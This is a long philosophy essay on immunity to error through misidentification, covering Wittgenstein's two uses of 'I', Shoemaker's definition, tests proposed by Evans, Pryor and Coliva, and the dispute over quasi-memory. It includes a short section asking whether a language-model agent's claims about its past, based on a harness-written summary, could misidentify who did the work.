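# Immunity to error through misidentification in memory and in an AI agent's summaries of its own past

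## What it is to be wrong about whom a judgment concerns

Every judgment rests on a ground, such as a feeling, a memory, a look in the mirror or a written record. A judgment "a is F", made on a given ground, is immune to error through misidentification when it cannot be wrong merely because the thing known to be F is not a. The standard example is a person who feels a pain and judges "I have toothache". She might be wrong in some way, but it is hard to see how she could be right that there is a toothache and wrong about whose it is.

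Sydney Shoemaker introduced the notion in his 1968 paper "Self-Reference and Self-Awareness". Howell (2007), in *Immunity to Error and Subjectivity*, notes that it has since appeared in work on personal identity, introspection and thoughts that involve words like "I" and "here". Philosophers hope it will help explain how people refer to themselves and know about themselves, although Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, a review of thirteen essays on the subject, adds the caution "if there is such a phenomenon".

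A judgment of the form "a is F" can be false because the person making it is wrong about what is so, or because they are wrong about which thing it is so of. This section concerns the second error. Recanati (2024), in *IEM explained*, illustrates both with a judgment that the cat is on the mat. The cat may be in the kitchen, and the person is wrong about where it is. Or the dog may be on the mat, and the person took it for the cat. The sentence "the cat is on the mat" is false in both cases, and the two mistakes can occur together, since someone who takes the dog for the cat will also be wrong about where the cat is.

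We can tell whether a mistake lies in the subject or the predicate of a judgment partly by what the person still knows after discovering it. Morgan (2018), in *Thinking about the body as subject*, describes a white vase in red light. Someone who judges "That vase is red" is wrong, but she still knows that the vase looks red, so her mistake was in the predicate. Someone else sees a tiger called Tommy, mistakes him for another called Tony, and judges that Tony is swishing his tail. She has to give up the claim about Tony, but she still knows that something is swishing its tail. Her mistake was in the subject, which is what philosophers in this debate mean by misidentification.

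### Wittgenstein's two uses of "I"

A mistake about the subject is always possible with cats and tigers, but sometimes seems impossible with "I". Ludwig Wittgenstein drew attention to this in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his students in Cambridge in 1933–34. In the Wittgenstein Project's edition, the passage distinguishes a "use as object" from a "use as subject".

In "My arm is broken", "my" is used as object. After an accident, a man might feel a pain in his arm, see a broken arm at his side and think it is his when it is his neighbour's. To say "my arm is broken" from what he sees, he has to recognise a particular person, and he can get this wrong. In "I have toothache", "I" is used as subject. Nobody says this by first finding a sufferer and then recognising the sufferer as himself. Wittgenstein thinks it would be nonsensical to ask someone who says he has toothache whether he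 is sure that it is he who has the pain. He compares the two uses with a pin game, in which failing to score is one of the hazards but having no balls come up after putting a penny in the slot is not.

Wittgenstein drew a more radical moral from this than most of his successors. In his view, someone who says "I have pain" makes no claim about anybody, any more than he would by moaning. Shoemaker credited the *Blue Book* with discovering a special immunity to error, but Wiseman (2019), in *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, argues that the thesis is not in Wittgenstein at all. The remark about moaning gives her some support, because if "I have pain" is not a statement about anyone, there is no judgment to be immune. The later debate does not depend on who is right about the *Blue Book*. Later writers treat "I have toothache" as an ordinary statement, true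 or false of the speaker, and ask why it seems that it cannot be false because the speaker has mistaken someone else for himself.

### Shoemaker's definition

Shoemaker started from the opposite property, that of being open to the error. His definition, which *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media* quotes from the paper of 1968, comes to this. A statement "a is F" is open to the error, relative to the term "a", when the following is possible:

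1. the speaker knows some particular thing to be F;
2. the speaker makes the mistake of asserting "a is F";
3. the speaker does so "because, and only because", he wrongly takes "a" to refer to the thing that he knows to be F.

A statement is immune when no such error is possible. Another of Wittgenstein's cases shows why each clause is needed. A man looks into a mirror and mistakes a bump on his neighbour's forehead for one on his own.

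The first clause requires the man to know, of the forehead in the mirror, that it has a bump on it. If the bump is really a flaw in the glass, "I have a bump on my forehead" may well be false, but he has not misidentified anyone, because there was no bump for him to assign to the wrong person. The words "some particular thing" mean that he must know this about that forehead, which is more than knowing that somebody has a bump. Later writers have asked whether Shoemaker should have required so much.

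The second clause of Shoemaker's definition is that the speaker's assertion is false. Suppose the man has a bump of his own that he has not noticed. He has still mistaken his neighbour's face for his own, but what he says is true by luck, so this is not a case of the error under Shoemaker's definition.

The third clause attributes the falsehood to a belief of the form "that one is me". This belief is an identity premise, since the speaker uses it to infer "I am F" from "that one is F". The word "only" means that nothing else is at fault. Once the man learns whose face is in the mirror, he can keep his other beliefs about it.

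Two other phrases in the definition are easy to miss. One is "relative to the term", which matters because a single sentence can be open to the error at one term and immune at another. Recanati imagines a tourist who opens her hotel window and says "I see the Eiffel Tower". She may be mistaking another monument for the tower, so she can be wrong about *what* she sees, but it seems she cannot be wrong about *who* sees it. The immune term does not have to be "I". In another of Recanati's examples, a bystander watches a man running very fast and judges "That man is in a serious hurry". It would make no sense for her to wonder whether somebody was in a hurry but perhaps not that man.

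The other phrase, "the following is possible", leaves open how far-fetched the possible case may be. A judgment has logical immunity if the error occurs in no possible case where the judgment has that ground, including cases of strange surgery and crossed nerves. It has merely de facto immunity if the error could happen but never does, because of how the world or some system happens to be arranged. Much of the dispute about memory is over which kind of immunity it has.

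### One sentence on two grounds

The same words can express a judgment that is immune to error through misidentification or one that is vulnerable to it. Sentences therefore cannot be sorted into immune and vulnerable ones, though Wittgenstein's examples may suggest otherwise.

A cyclist who has come off her bike feels a sting in her shin and something warm running down it, and she judges "I am bleeding". She could be wrong, since the warm liquid might be tea from a broken flask. But it seems she could not be right, on the basis of that feeling, that somebody's shin is bleeding and wrong about whose shin it is. An hour later, in the mirror of a crowded washroom, she sees a muddy face under a club helmet, with blood on the chin, and again judges "I am bleeding". This time her judgment depends on two premises, that the rider in the mirror is bleeding and that she is that rider. The second is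 an identity premise. If the face belongs to a clubmate at the next basin, that premise is false and her conclusion may be false too.

A person can rely on an identification without consciously working through the steps. Morgan's example is recognizing a tiger: the recognition can be instantaneous, and "That tiger is Tony" can still be part of what supports the final belief. Recanati illustrates how immunity depends on a judgment's grounds with the example of crossed legs, which a person may feel from the inside or see in a mirror. He calls this dependence perhaps the most fundamental observation about the phenomenon.

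The immunity of the felt case is disputed. Morgan reports that most philosophers who have discussed the matter deny that judgments about one's own body ever have the immunity in its fullest sense, though he disagrees with them. If a surgeon connected a person's nerves to somebody else's leg, for example, that person might feel the leg bleeding and wrongly judge "I am bleeding." Anyone who shares the majority's doubt can replace "I am bleeding" with "I am in pain" and keep the contrast, with a grimacing face in the mirror instead of a bloody one.

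A judgment about oneself can also be based on words, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* shows. If a man called Smith judges from introspection that he is jealous of somebody, he cannot have mistaken another person for the jealous one. But he might instead reach a judgment with the same content by overhearing his analyst say that "Smith" is jealous. Smith is a common name, and the analyst may have been talking about another patient, so Smith now has to be right about whom the remark concerned.

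### What the immunity leaves open

A judgment that is immune to error through misidentification can still be false. "I am in pain", judged by introspection, is as good an example of an immune judgment as there is, yet it certainly seems, as Morgan says, that a person might mistake an itch for a pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of mistaking a sensation of cold for pain. If the tourist at the window is hallucinating, she sees no monument, and "I see the Eiffel Tower" is false. These are all mistakes about the predicate, and immunity does not protect against them.

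Some philosophers doubt that anyone can be wrong about a pain. Morgan has a reply that does not depend on the itch example. If immunity and infallibility were the same, there would have been no point in introducing immunity, because infallibility, the older and simpler notion, would have been enough for every question in the debate.

Immunity is also different from reliability, because it rules out only one kind of mistake and leaves open how often a judgment is true. A woman who lives alone and sees blood on her chin in her bathroom mirror will almost never be wrong about whose chin it is. Her judgment still lacks immunity, because it rests on the premise that she is the person in the mirror. A patient with a fever may repeatedly report feeling things that are not happening to him, and be wrong each time without mistaking another person for himself.

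### Remembering what one did

Psychologists and philosophers distinguish two types of memory for things that people can state. Episodic memory is usually understood as the capacity to remember specific episodes or events (Teng 2024). The other type is memory of facts, as when a man knows that he had measles at the age of two because his mother told him, but remembers nothing of it. Teng's example of episodic memory is someone who looks through old photographs, finds one of herself at a beach in Bali, and then recalls the trip, a bad sunburn and a visit to the local hospital the next day. She remembers the sunburn as someone who experienced it.

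The photograph and the memory may both lead her to judge "I was on that beach". When she judges from the photograph, she relies on an identity premise, "The person in the picture is me", which could be false if she has a sister who looks like her. She seems to need no such premise when she judges from memory. She does not first recall that *somebody* had a sunburn and then work out from the person's appearance that it was her.

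The claim about memory is that someone who remembers doing something can be wrong about what was done, but not by mistaking the person who did it for herself. She may remember locking the front door when it was the back door, or last Tuesday when it was Monday, or she may have dreamed the whole thing. But "You do remember the door being locked, from the point of view of the person with the key, only you have mixed that person up with yourself" does not sound like an explanation of any mistake people make.

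Philosophers disagree about whether misidentification could *ever* be the explanation. Fernández (2014), in *Memory and immunity to error through misidentification*, defends the view that judgments based on episodic memory are immune to it. Shoemaker thought they are immune only de facto, because he could conceive of quasi-memory, a state like memory that may come from another person's past. Gareth Evans disagreed, and García-Carpintero (2024), in *Memory-based reference and immunity to error through misidentification*, defends Shoemaker's side against more recent arguments. All of them accept that people do not make this mistake in ordinary life, but they disagree about whether the nature of memory rules it out or human minds just happen to work in a way that prevents it.

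### An agent that reads about its past

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A language-model agent is a model working on a task inside another program, the harness, which feeds it text, carries out the actions it requests, such as opening a file or running code, and adds the results to what it reads next. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only that text to go on. An agent in the sixth hour of a job can report that it changed a file in the first hour because the text it reads still includes a record of the change. But a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a long job produces more than will fit. The harness may then replace the older part of the history with a shorter summary, and the agent continues from the summary.

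Suppose the summary contains the line "deleted the old login page", and the agent later tells its user "I deleted the old login page". If "judgment" may cover a first-person claim that an agent produces and acts on, we can ask, as Shoemaker does, whether this claim could be false only because someone else deleted the page. The summary is similar to the analyst's remark about Smith because it is a description of someone's work, and a harness can certainly give an agent a record of another agent's work. But Smith knows other things about himself and can ask whether the remark he overhears fits. The agent may have no information about those hours except the summary. It is also not obvious that the agent ever takes a step of the form "the one who did this is me", and that step can't be false if the agent never takes it.

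## Tests for whether a judgment can misidentify its subject

Philosophers have proposed several tests for immunity. Under some, a judgment is immune if it involves no step like "that one is me", while others require more. The tests' results differ most for judgments that people make without any reasoning.

### Looking for an identity premise

The simplest test comes from Gareth Evans's book *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). We take the ground of a judgment "I am F" and ask whether it supports the judgment only with the help of an identity premise. If so, the judgment is identification-dependent. If the ground supports "I am F" without that help, the judgment is identification-free. Recanati writes out both patterns for someone who judges that her legs are crossed. In the first, she sees a pair of legs in a mirror:

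1. Those legs are crossed.
2. Those legs are my legs.
3. So my legs are crossed.

In the second, she feels the position of her legs from the inside, and the pattern has only one line:

1. My legs are crossed.

In the mirror pattern, line 2 can be false while line 1 is true. Wright (2012) calls this the Basic Case of error through misidentification.

This mistake has nothing to do with what the word "I" refers to. Howell imagines a man who believes he is facing a mirror, sees another man in a fine suit, and judges "I am wearing an excellent suit". His "I" refers to himself, as it always does, and he understands this, but he is wrong about who is wearing the suit. Annalisa Coliva likewise warns against confusing immunity, which only some first-person thoughts have, with what is special about all of them.

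It can be hard to tell whether someone's ground for a judgment includes an identity premise, because people seldom spell out their reasons. Morgan counts an identity belief as part of the basis of a judgment if it helps to sustain the judgment and the person would appeal to it when asked for reasons. Wright sees a problem with relying on such answers, because people who are pressed for reasons may come up with new ones on the spot. If asked why he thinks his Aunt Lilian is wearing an extraordinary hat, he might reply that this woman is his aunt and that anyone can see the hat, but his reply would not prove that he relied on the identity earlier.

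Recanati's test is instead whether a person is disposed to retreat to a weaker claim when corrected. Someone who sees a dog on the mat and takes it for the cat will say, when corrected, that some animal is on the mat and she thought it was the cat. She separates the two claims even though she never consciously inferred one from the other. Someone who feels that her legs are crossed has no such weaker claim to make.

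As Morgan points out, a judgment that rests on no other belief automatically passes the identity-premise test, however strangely the information reached the thinker. If a surgeon has connected a person's nerves to somebody else's leg, that person's judgment "I am bleeding" still passes, because he bases it directly on what he feels. Many philosophers dislike this consequence. Anyone who thinks this person has mistaken the leg's owner for himself needs a different test.

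### Pryor's skunk

James Pryor offered a test in his 1999 paper "Immunity to Error through Misidentification", which distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In de re misidentification, a person believes of a particular thing that it is *F* and wrongly takes that thing to be *a*. In Pryor's example, someone sees that a man in a blue coat is carrying a gun, mistakes him for Sam, and concludes that Sam is carrying a gun. The case of the legs in the mirror has the same form. In which-misidentification, a person has grounds to know that something is *F* but is wrong about which thing it is.

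Pryor's example of which-misidentification involves a man who smells skunk and sees several animals rummaging in his garden. None of them has a skunk's white stripes, but he believes some skunks lack them. He goes closer, sniffs, and judges of the smallest animal, "That is a skunk in my garden". There are several skunks in the garden, but the smallest animal is not one of them.

McGlynn (2020), in *Immunity to wh-misidentification*, explains what makes the skunk example a case of which-misidentification. The smell puts the man in a position to know that there is a skunk in his garden. Partly because of the smell, he takes himself to be justified in thinking that the small animal is a skunk. But the smell comes from other animals. Before he settled on the small animal, there was no particular animal that he knew to be a skunk, so he hasn't mistaken one known skunk for another animal.

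Lafraire, in *Two Notions of (Mis)-Identification*, credits Pryor with filling a gap in Evans's account, but Coliva argued in 2006 that there was no gap. She thinks the man does rely on an identity premise, "This animal is the animal responsible for the smell". He reaches his conclusion by combining this with the premise that the animal responsible for the smell is a skunk, just as the woman reaches hers by relying on the mirror.

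McGlynn replies that the man has no reason to think that only one animal is responsible for the smell, so it is implausible that he reasons about "the" animal responsible. Weakening the premise to "This animal is one of those responsible for the smell" would fit the story, but it would not help Coliva, because the weaker premise is not an identity.

Another of Pryor's examples, which Morgan retells, is at least as hard as the previous one to describe as a case of false identity. Someone in a hall of mirrors judges that a little girl is standing about ten feet in front of him, when she is some distance behind him. He can still know that a girl is somewhere near. He is wrong about where she is, but he has not picked out the right place and then confused it with another.

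Coliva has a better case with an example of Wright's. A man lost in a desert finds footprints, takes them for his own, and concludes that he is going round in circles. McGlynn thinks the man reasons to the best explanation: somebody has come this way, and a second walker with feet of that size is unlikely, so the prints must be his. Coliva thinks the man relies on the identity "I am the person who made these footprints". Her reading is more natural here than in the garden example because a single trail normally has a single maker.

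Pryor held that a judgment immune to which-misidentification is also immune to de re misidentification, but not the other way round. *Which-Object Misidentification* points out that this is hard to reconcile with treating the two errors as mutually exclusive, as Pryor seems to do when he denies that the mistake about Sam is a which-misidentification. The paper recommends broadening the definition of which-misidentification to include de re misidentification, which would allow one test to detect both.

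### What survives the correction

Pryor's distinction yields the survival test for a judgment that *a* is F. Suppose the thinker learns that *a* is not F. If the same ground still lets him know that *something* is F, the judgment is vulnerable to error through misidentification.

The man in the garden can learn that the small animal is not a skunk and still know from the smell that there is a skunk nearby. The woman at the mirror can learn that the legs are her neighbour's and still know that somebody's legs are crossed. But if she judges from feeling that her legs are crossed, and then learns that they are straight, the feeling gives her no reason to think that anybody's legs are crossed. Concluding that somebody's legs are crossed would then be "a wild shot in the dark", a phrase of Evans's that Recanati quotes.

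The result of the survival test depends on how the thinker learns of her mistake. If a trustworthy informant says "Your legs are not crossed, but somebody's are", she will know that somebody's legs are crossed, but only from the informant. Joel Smith used a case like this in 2006 to argue that the test is too strict. A man judges that he sees a barn, then reliably learns that someone else's seeing a barn is causing his visual impression. He can still know that someone sees a barn, so even "I see a barn" seems to fail the test. McGlynn answers that this knowledge must come from the man's original ground, whereas here it comes from the correction.

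Pryor tried to enforce this by allowing only corrections that undercut a ground without adding evidence against the judgment. If a man thinks a wall is blue, "Your eyes aren't working well today" undercuts his ground, while "The wall is not blue" also gives him evidence that he is wrong. Morgan objects that this restriction is not enough. Suppose someone tells a thinker that his judgment "a is F" does not come from a's being F, and that it either comes from something else's being F or does not come from anything's being F. If this information can leave the thinker entitled to "Something is F", it can do so for any judgment that might be mistaken, and immunity becomes the same as infallibility.

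Morgan's own version of the test leaves out corrections. On this version, a judgment that a is F can misidentify its subject if the person could know on the same ground that something is F even if "a is F" is false. This works for the garden and the hall of mirrors, but McGlynn raises two difficulties. One is that if burning tyres produced the smell and there were no skunks at all, the man could not know that there was a skunk in his garden, so Morgan's test would count his judgment as immune even though his reasoning is the same as before.

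The other difficulty is that Morgan's reason for adopting the test, that nobody can gain knowledge by inference from a falsehood, faces an apparent counterexample. Suppose a speaker counts 67 people in a room of 66 and infers that her hundred handouts will be enough. She seems to know this, although she inferred it from a false count. In *Memory without identity*, Morgan suggests some replies but does not rely on them. He now thinks there are several notions of which-misidentification and no fact about which is the right one. The survival test is still useful if we add McGlynn's restriction that the correction must not supply the knowledge that is supposed to survive.

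### Identities in the background

A judgment can also depend on something that the thinker never uses as a premise. Wright looks out of his window and sees a jay in the crab apple tree. He does not infer that there is a jay there from the premise that his eyes are working, or that he is not looking at a clever painting on the glass. But if he doubted either of these, he would doubt that his experience justified his belief about the jay, so they are background presuppositions of his judgment. Morgan compares the difference between grounds and presuppositions to the difference between recall and recognition. A thinker could cite a ground when challenged, but he may not see that a presupposition is relevant until somebody else brings it up, just as a person who could not name the capital of Tuvalu might recognise "Funafuti" as the right answer.

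Coliva (2006) argues that an identity can be a presupposition of this kind. A woman who feels that her legs are crossed does not reason from "I am the person whose legs are causing this feeling", but if she came to doubt this, she could not reasonably go on judging that her legs were crossed. For Coliva, a judgment presupposes an identity if a rational thinker with the necessary concepts would withdraw the judgment once the identity came into question. Since the identity could be false, the woman's judgment could misidentify its subject even though she does not infer it from the identity. Wright draws the same conclusion about this case, and both extend the reasoning to memory.

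Morgan replies that by this standard no judgment is immune. In Morgan's example, whenever a certain man is in pain, he presses a button that gives a woman an itch. She mistakes the itch for a pain and judges "I am in pain". If somebody convinced her of this, she would withdraw her judgment, because she would doubt that she was the person whose pain caused it. Her identity with that person therefore meets Coliva's condition too. We can construct an identity of the same kind for any judgment "a is F", since a clever argument might persuade somebody to doubt even an infallible one.

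Morgan also suggests that the test goes wrong by giving the woman with crossed legs new information. Telling her "You are not the person whose legs are causing this feeling" implies that there is such a person, so her reaction does not show what her original judgment rested on.

I think this is a serious problem for Coliva's test, but it doesn't show that identities are never presupposed. A stricter test might count the identity about the legs as a presupposition of the felt judgment, but not the one about pain. Morgan argues that Coliva and Wright have not provided such a test, and their verdict about the legs depends on the one they gave.

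### Logical and de facto immunity

Coliva holds that judgments about the legs a person feels have only de facto immunity, because crossed nerves could make someone confuse their own legs with another person's, though she does not think there is any real danger of this. She thinks judgments about introspected pain have logical immunity because nothing could cause a person to misidentify whose pain it is.

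The expression "de facto immunity" can mislead. Morgan observes that a person who is de facto in charge really is in charge, but calling the Moon de facto immune from the spread of Covid-19 does not imply that it is immune. He thinks that judgments with merely de facto immunity are, like the Moon, not really immune, but that misidentification occurs only in worlds very different from ours.

De facto immunity also requires more than a good record of accuracy. Howell quotes John Campbell's idea that some ways of finding things out are "dedicated" to one particular object. In ordinary human bodies, the nerves that give a person the feeling of crossed legs run only to that person's own legs. A mirror isn't dedicated in this way, because it reflects whoever stands in front of it, even if only one person ever does.

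Shoemaker also used the terms "absolute" and "circumstantial", which are easy to confuse with these. As Howell explains them, a judgment has absolute immunity if it is immune on every possible ground, and circumstantial immunity if it is immune on only some grounds, like the cyclist's "I am bleeding".

We test for absolute immunity by varying the ground of a judgment, and for logical immunity by keeping the ground fixed and varying everything else. "I have a toothache" may therefore have logical immunity when someone judges it from the feeling, but still lack absolute immunity. Howell suggests that a man might see his twin clutching his jaw, mistake him for his own reflection, and conclude that he himself has a toothache. Howell thinks that every judgment could have some ground that allows this kind of mistake, so that none has absolute immunity.

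The following table applies the tests to three judgments. In the third, a woman finds a diary and reads "Walked to the harbour". She has no memory of such a walk, but she believes the diary is hers and judges "I walked to the harbour".

| Test | Mirror: "I am bleeding" | Felt pain: "I am in pain" | Diary: "I walked to the harbour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ground need an identity premise? | Yes: "That person is me" | No | Yes: "The writer of this diary is me" |
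| If it was not her, can she still know from the same ground that it was someone? | Yes | No | Yes, if the diary is reliable |
| Is an identity presupposed in the background? | It is already a premise | Disputed | At least this, if she never thinks about whose diary it is |
| What immunity does the judgment have? | None | Logical, on the usual view | None, or de facto if nobody else could have written in it |

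The diary is harder to classify than the mirror if the woman reads the line and simply believes that she took the walk. If someone asked her why she believed it, she would probably say "It's in my diary", and so assume that the diary is hers. But even if she had no such reply, her judgment would fail the survival test, because if she learned that the diary was her sister's, she could still know from the entry that somebody had walked to the harbour.

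### Does immunity matter?

Howell thinks that philosophers have overstated the importance of immunity, and argues that it cannot explain what is special about knowing oneself from the first-person perspective. Many of them hoped that it could explain this without the claim, associated with Descartes, that people are infallible about their own minds.

One reason is that judgments about other people can be immune too, such as the bystander's judgment about the running man. Howell could make such a judgment about a "shabby pedagogue" in a mirror without realising that he was looking at himself.

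Howell also thinks that immunity is too easy to produce. He defines a professor as having "burning ears" when the professor hears people talking, feels convinced that they are talking about him, and is right. Relative to that source, the professor cannot be wrong about whom they mean. Howell also imagines seeing through his brother's eyes, with everything taking on a red tinge exactly when his brother is looking at him. His judgment "I am wearing an orange tie" is immune relative to this source, although he is looking at himself much as anyone else might.

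Philosophers could try to avoid these examples by considering only absolute immunity, but Howell has argued that no judgment has it. He accepts that judgments about conscious experience are special, because other people's evidence does not seem able to overturn them. If a dentist told a patient "You have no nerve in that tooth, so you must have someone else's tooth in mind", the patient could answer that she certainly felt a pain. In Howell's view, she is secure against mistaking who is in pain because she is secure about the pain itself, so Cartesian certainty explains the case without any appeal to immunity.

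The examples about sources are the weakest part of this argument. "Burning ears" is defined so that the professor must be right. But he has only a voice and a feeling of conviction to go on, and he would have both even if the students were discussing a colleague. If we take these as his ground, he can be wrong about whom they mean. We could make any judgment infallible in the same way, by describing its source as "seeing accurately". The red tinge is different, because Howell could use it to recognise himself. But then he needs the premise that the man who appears with the tinge is him. The arrangement makes that premise reliably true, which gives him de facto immunity at most.

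The best reply to Howell's main argument gives immunity a more modest role. McGlynn does not discuss Howell, but he connects misidentification with a problem about knowledge that Edmund Gettier raised in 1963. In one of Gettier's cases, a man has good evidence that Jones will get a job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, the man himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, because his evidence was about Jones's coins.

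A judgment that misidentifies its subject can be true without being knowledge. Suppose someone takes a stranger for Lisa and judges that Lisa sees a barn. The evidence is about the stranger, so if Lisa is looking at a barn somewhere else, the judgment is true only by luck. If we know whether a judgment is immune to this error, we also know whether it could fall short of knowledge in this way, and what the thinker could still believe if she discovered a mistake. This matters for judgments about oneself and about someone else.

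Infallibility could not explain immunity, since the bystander's judgment about the running man is immune even though the bystander can be wrong about him. Philosophers who accept this can still disagree about whether all cases of immunity have the same explanation. Recanati thinks they do, and reports that Wright expects the explanation to vary from case to case. Howell is right that immunity is not what makes a judgment first-personal.

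## Quasi-memory and the dispute between Shoemaker and Evans

In *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970), Shoemaker asked whether the immunity of memory judgments is a fact about memory or only about how we use the word "remember". To find out, he introduced quasi-memory, a memory-like state that may come from another person's past. Gareth Evans replied that such a state would not show what Shoemaker thought it did, and philosophers are still divided between the two positions.

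### The immunity that Shoemaker claimed for memory

Shoemaker compares two reports that a man might make from memory. The first is "John shouted that Johnson should be impeached". The man may remember the scene perfectly and still be wrong, because the person shouting only looked and sounded like John. He may have made this mistake at the time or later, while thinking over what he remembered, but in neither case would it be a fault in his memory. The second report is "I shouted that Johnson should be impeached". The man may misremember the incident, but according to Shoemaker he can't remember it fully and accurately and still be mistaken in thinking that the person he remembers shouting was himself.

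Shoemaker claimed this only for some memories, because he thought memory preserves immunity but does not create it. A person's memory judgment "I was F" is immune only if the judgment "I am F", as she could have made it at the time, was immune too. Suppose a woman once saw somebody blushing in a mirror and took the person for herself. Her later report "I blushed when Jones made that remark" is as open to the error as her original judgment was.

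Shoemaker also excluded a case that resembles misidentification. Jones says "You are a fool" to someone, and a bystander wrongly thinks that Jones is speaking to him. Later the bystander says "I remember Jones calling me a fool". He knows that Jones called someone a fool, but he does not know this of any particular person. Pryor later called this kind of mistake which-misidentification. Shoemaker had only de re misidentification in mind, so his argument about memory requires a person who knows something about the past of a particular other person.

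### Why he introduced quasi-memory

In 1941, Paul Grice held that people can remember only their own experiences, but he saw that this would be trivial if "memory" simply meant knowledge of one's own past experiences. If a woman knew about a past event the way people know what they remember, except that somebody else had witnessed it, we might refuse to call this "remembering". If that is our only objection, we are disagreeing only about how to use the word.

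Shoemaker therefore distinguished the kind of knowledge that memory gives from what the word "remember" implies. When a person remembers an event, her present state of mind corresponds to an earlier state in which she saw the event, took part in it or was otherwise directly aware of it. The earlier state must have been her own, a requirement Shoemaker calls the previous awareness condition. Quasi-memory requires only that the earlier state was *someone's*. Remembering is then a special case of quasi-remembering, and Shoemaker believes it is the only kind that actually occurs. What people work out from diaries, photographs or layers of rock is not quasi-memory, because they infer it from present evidence.

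One of his two reasons for wanting the notion concerned John Locke's idea that memory makes someone the same person over time. Joseph Butler had objected that this is circular, since an experience has to be yours before you can remember it. A theory that uses quasi-memory instead avoids the circle, because we can say that someone quasi-remembers an experience without first settling whose it was. John McDowell argued that Butler's kind of objection also applies to these newer theories. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) defends them with Coliva's distinction between two types of immunity.

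The other reason concerned how people know about their own pasts. Shoemaker had claimed in earlier work that people don't need evidence of identity to know that a remembered experience was their own. But if people could quasi-remember the experiences of others, it would make sense for them to ask whether a quasi-remembered experience was their own and to look for evidence.

### Quasi-memory with and without a cause

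Shoemaker first considers a weak version of quasi-memory, in which the present state only has to match a past state that someone had. A person could then quasi-remember an action "from the inside", as the person who did it was aware of it, and wrongly judge "I did that" even if her quasi-memory was as accurate and complete as possible. The same holds for pains, thoughts and decisions.

This weak version would tell people very little. A man who remembers an explosion outside his house can be confident about where it happened, because he must have been there, and he has never been anywhere with a duplicate of his house. If he only quasi-remembered the explosion, he would have to rule out a duplicate anywhere in the universe at any time. If he quasi-remembered a stone rolling down a hill, he could not even be sure that it had rolled all the way down, because his quasi-memory might join one person's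 view of the top half of one hill to someone else's view of the bottom half of another.

The stronger version also requires the past experience to cause the quasi-memory by the kind of route that produces ordinary memories. Later writers usually mean this version. Under it, people can quasi-remember other people's pasts only if these causal routes branch, so that more than one person has mental states that come from the same past. This might happen if people split in two like amoebas. In another of Shoemaker's examples, the blood stores memories, and a patient who receives a transfusion begins to quasi-remember a few of the donor's actions from the inside, although the patient and the donor are still different people and only the donor performed those actions.

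Shoemaker thinks that even this patient would have some special access to his own past. The patient's own memories must outnumber those he got from any one donor, since otherwise the donor's life would count as the main one and his own as only a contribution to it. So without other evidence, the patient may think he is more likely than any other given person to have done an action he quasi-remembers.

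Shoemaker's conclusion about immunity depends on the meaning of "remember". If remembering an experience implies that it was one's own, a woman who knows that she remembers an action from the inside can't sensibly ask whether the action was hers. But a state of the same kind could come from somebody else's past, so the judgment "I did that" lacks *logical* immunity when it is based on such a state. It has de facto immunity because no such state actually comes from somebody else's past, and it would lose that immunity in a world where people quasi-remembered the pasts of others. Shoemaker suspected that ordinary usage does not settle whether "remember" implies that the experience was one's own.

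Shoemaker admitted that the mistake would be very different from ordinary misidentification. Someone who wrongly reports "John saw a canary" may have relied on how the man looked. Someone who quasi-remembers seeing a canary and wrongly reports "I saw a canary" has not relied on how anyone looked, and she did not make her mistake when the bird appeared. Shoemaker thinks the mistake could only be based on the false belief that the causal route behind her quasi-memory had not branched. Few people have ever had a belief about such routes, so the assumption that the route did not branch looks more like one of Coliva's background presuppositions than like a premise.

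### Jane's memories of Venice

Derek Parfit took up quasi-memory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On his definition (quoted in part in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*), a person has a quasi-memory of an experience if she seems to remember having it, someone did have it, and her apparent memory depends causally on that experience in the right way. In his best-known example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Venice, but she now seems to remember looking across the water there at a white church against a dark thundercloud, a scene Paul once saw.

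Parfit's Jane knows about the operation, so she need not make any mistake. To make the story a test of immunity, suppose that she has forgotten it and judges "I saw that church". The argument that memory judgments are vulnerable then goes as follows:

1. An apparent memory can come from someone else's experience by the kind of causal route that produces ordinary memories.
2. Jane has the same ground for "I saw that church" as an ordinary rememberer would have.
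3. On this ground, Jane knows of Paul, or at least of someone, that he saw the church.
4. Her judgment is false only because she wrongly takes herself to be the person who saw it.
5. A judgment has logical immunity only if this error occurs in no possible case where the judgment has that ground.
6. So memory judgments do not have logical immunity.

The fifth step only states what logical immunity is. The first step is more open to doubt than it looks, because Marya Schechtman thinks that what a memory represents depends partly on the rest of a person's psychology, and that a transplant would lose some of that content. If Paul remembers the church as the place where he quarrelled with his wife, it is hard to see how Jane could acquire *that* memory. Sven Bernecker replies in *Further thoughts on memory* that the content of a mental state depends on the person's relations to her physical and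 social surroundings, and that amnesia and multiple personality make Schechtman's view implausible. The argument about immunity does not require a complete transfer, since it works if Jane acquires only the view of a church across the water.

Someone could reject the second step by saying that an ordinary rememberer's ground is her *remembering* the church, which Jane does not do. If this just means that an experience must have been one's own to count as remembered, it repeats Grice's trivial point and protects memory no better than Howell's definition of "burning ears" protects the professor. A philosopher might instead hold that real remembering connects a person to her past in a way that no copy could, even though she would not notice the difference. That would be a substantive theory of memory and need its own defence.

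Evans disagrees with the third step, which also has a stronger and a weaker version. Shoemaker's definition requires the stronger one, that Jane knows something about Paul in particular, and his defenders could say that her apparent memory is about Paul because it came from him. Pryor relied on the weaker claim that she knows that *someone* saw the church, and concluded that memory judgments are vulnerable to which-misidentification.

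### Evans's reply

In chapter 7 of *The Varieties of Reference*, Evans denies that the procedure Shoemaker describes would produce knowledge about the other person, though he does not deny that surgeons might one day perform it. Shoemaker defines quasi-memory by its origin, and Evans points out that this leaves open what it represents, just as we could sort letters by town of origin without learning anything about their contents. The definition does not rule out that an apparent memory of seeing a church is always an apparent memory of *oneself* seeing it.

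Evans thinks that it is, so Jane's apparent memory represents Jane looking at the church. Since she never did, she has an illusion about her own past. Shoemaker holds that she knows someone saw the church and wrongly adds "and it was I". Evans replies that she never gets the first part separately from memory, so her error can't consist in adding the second.

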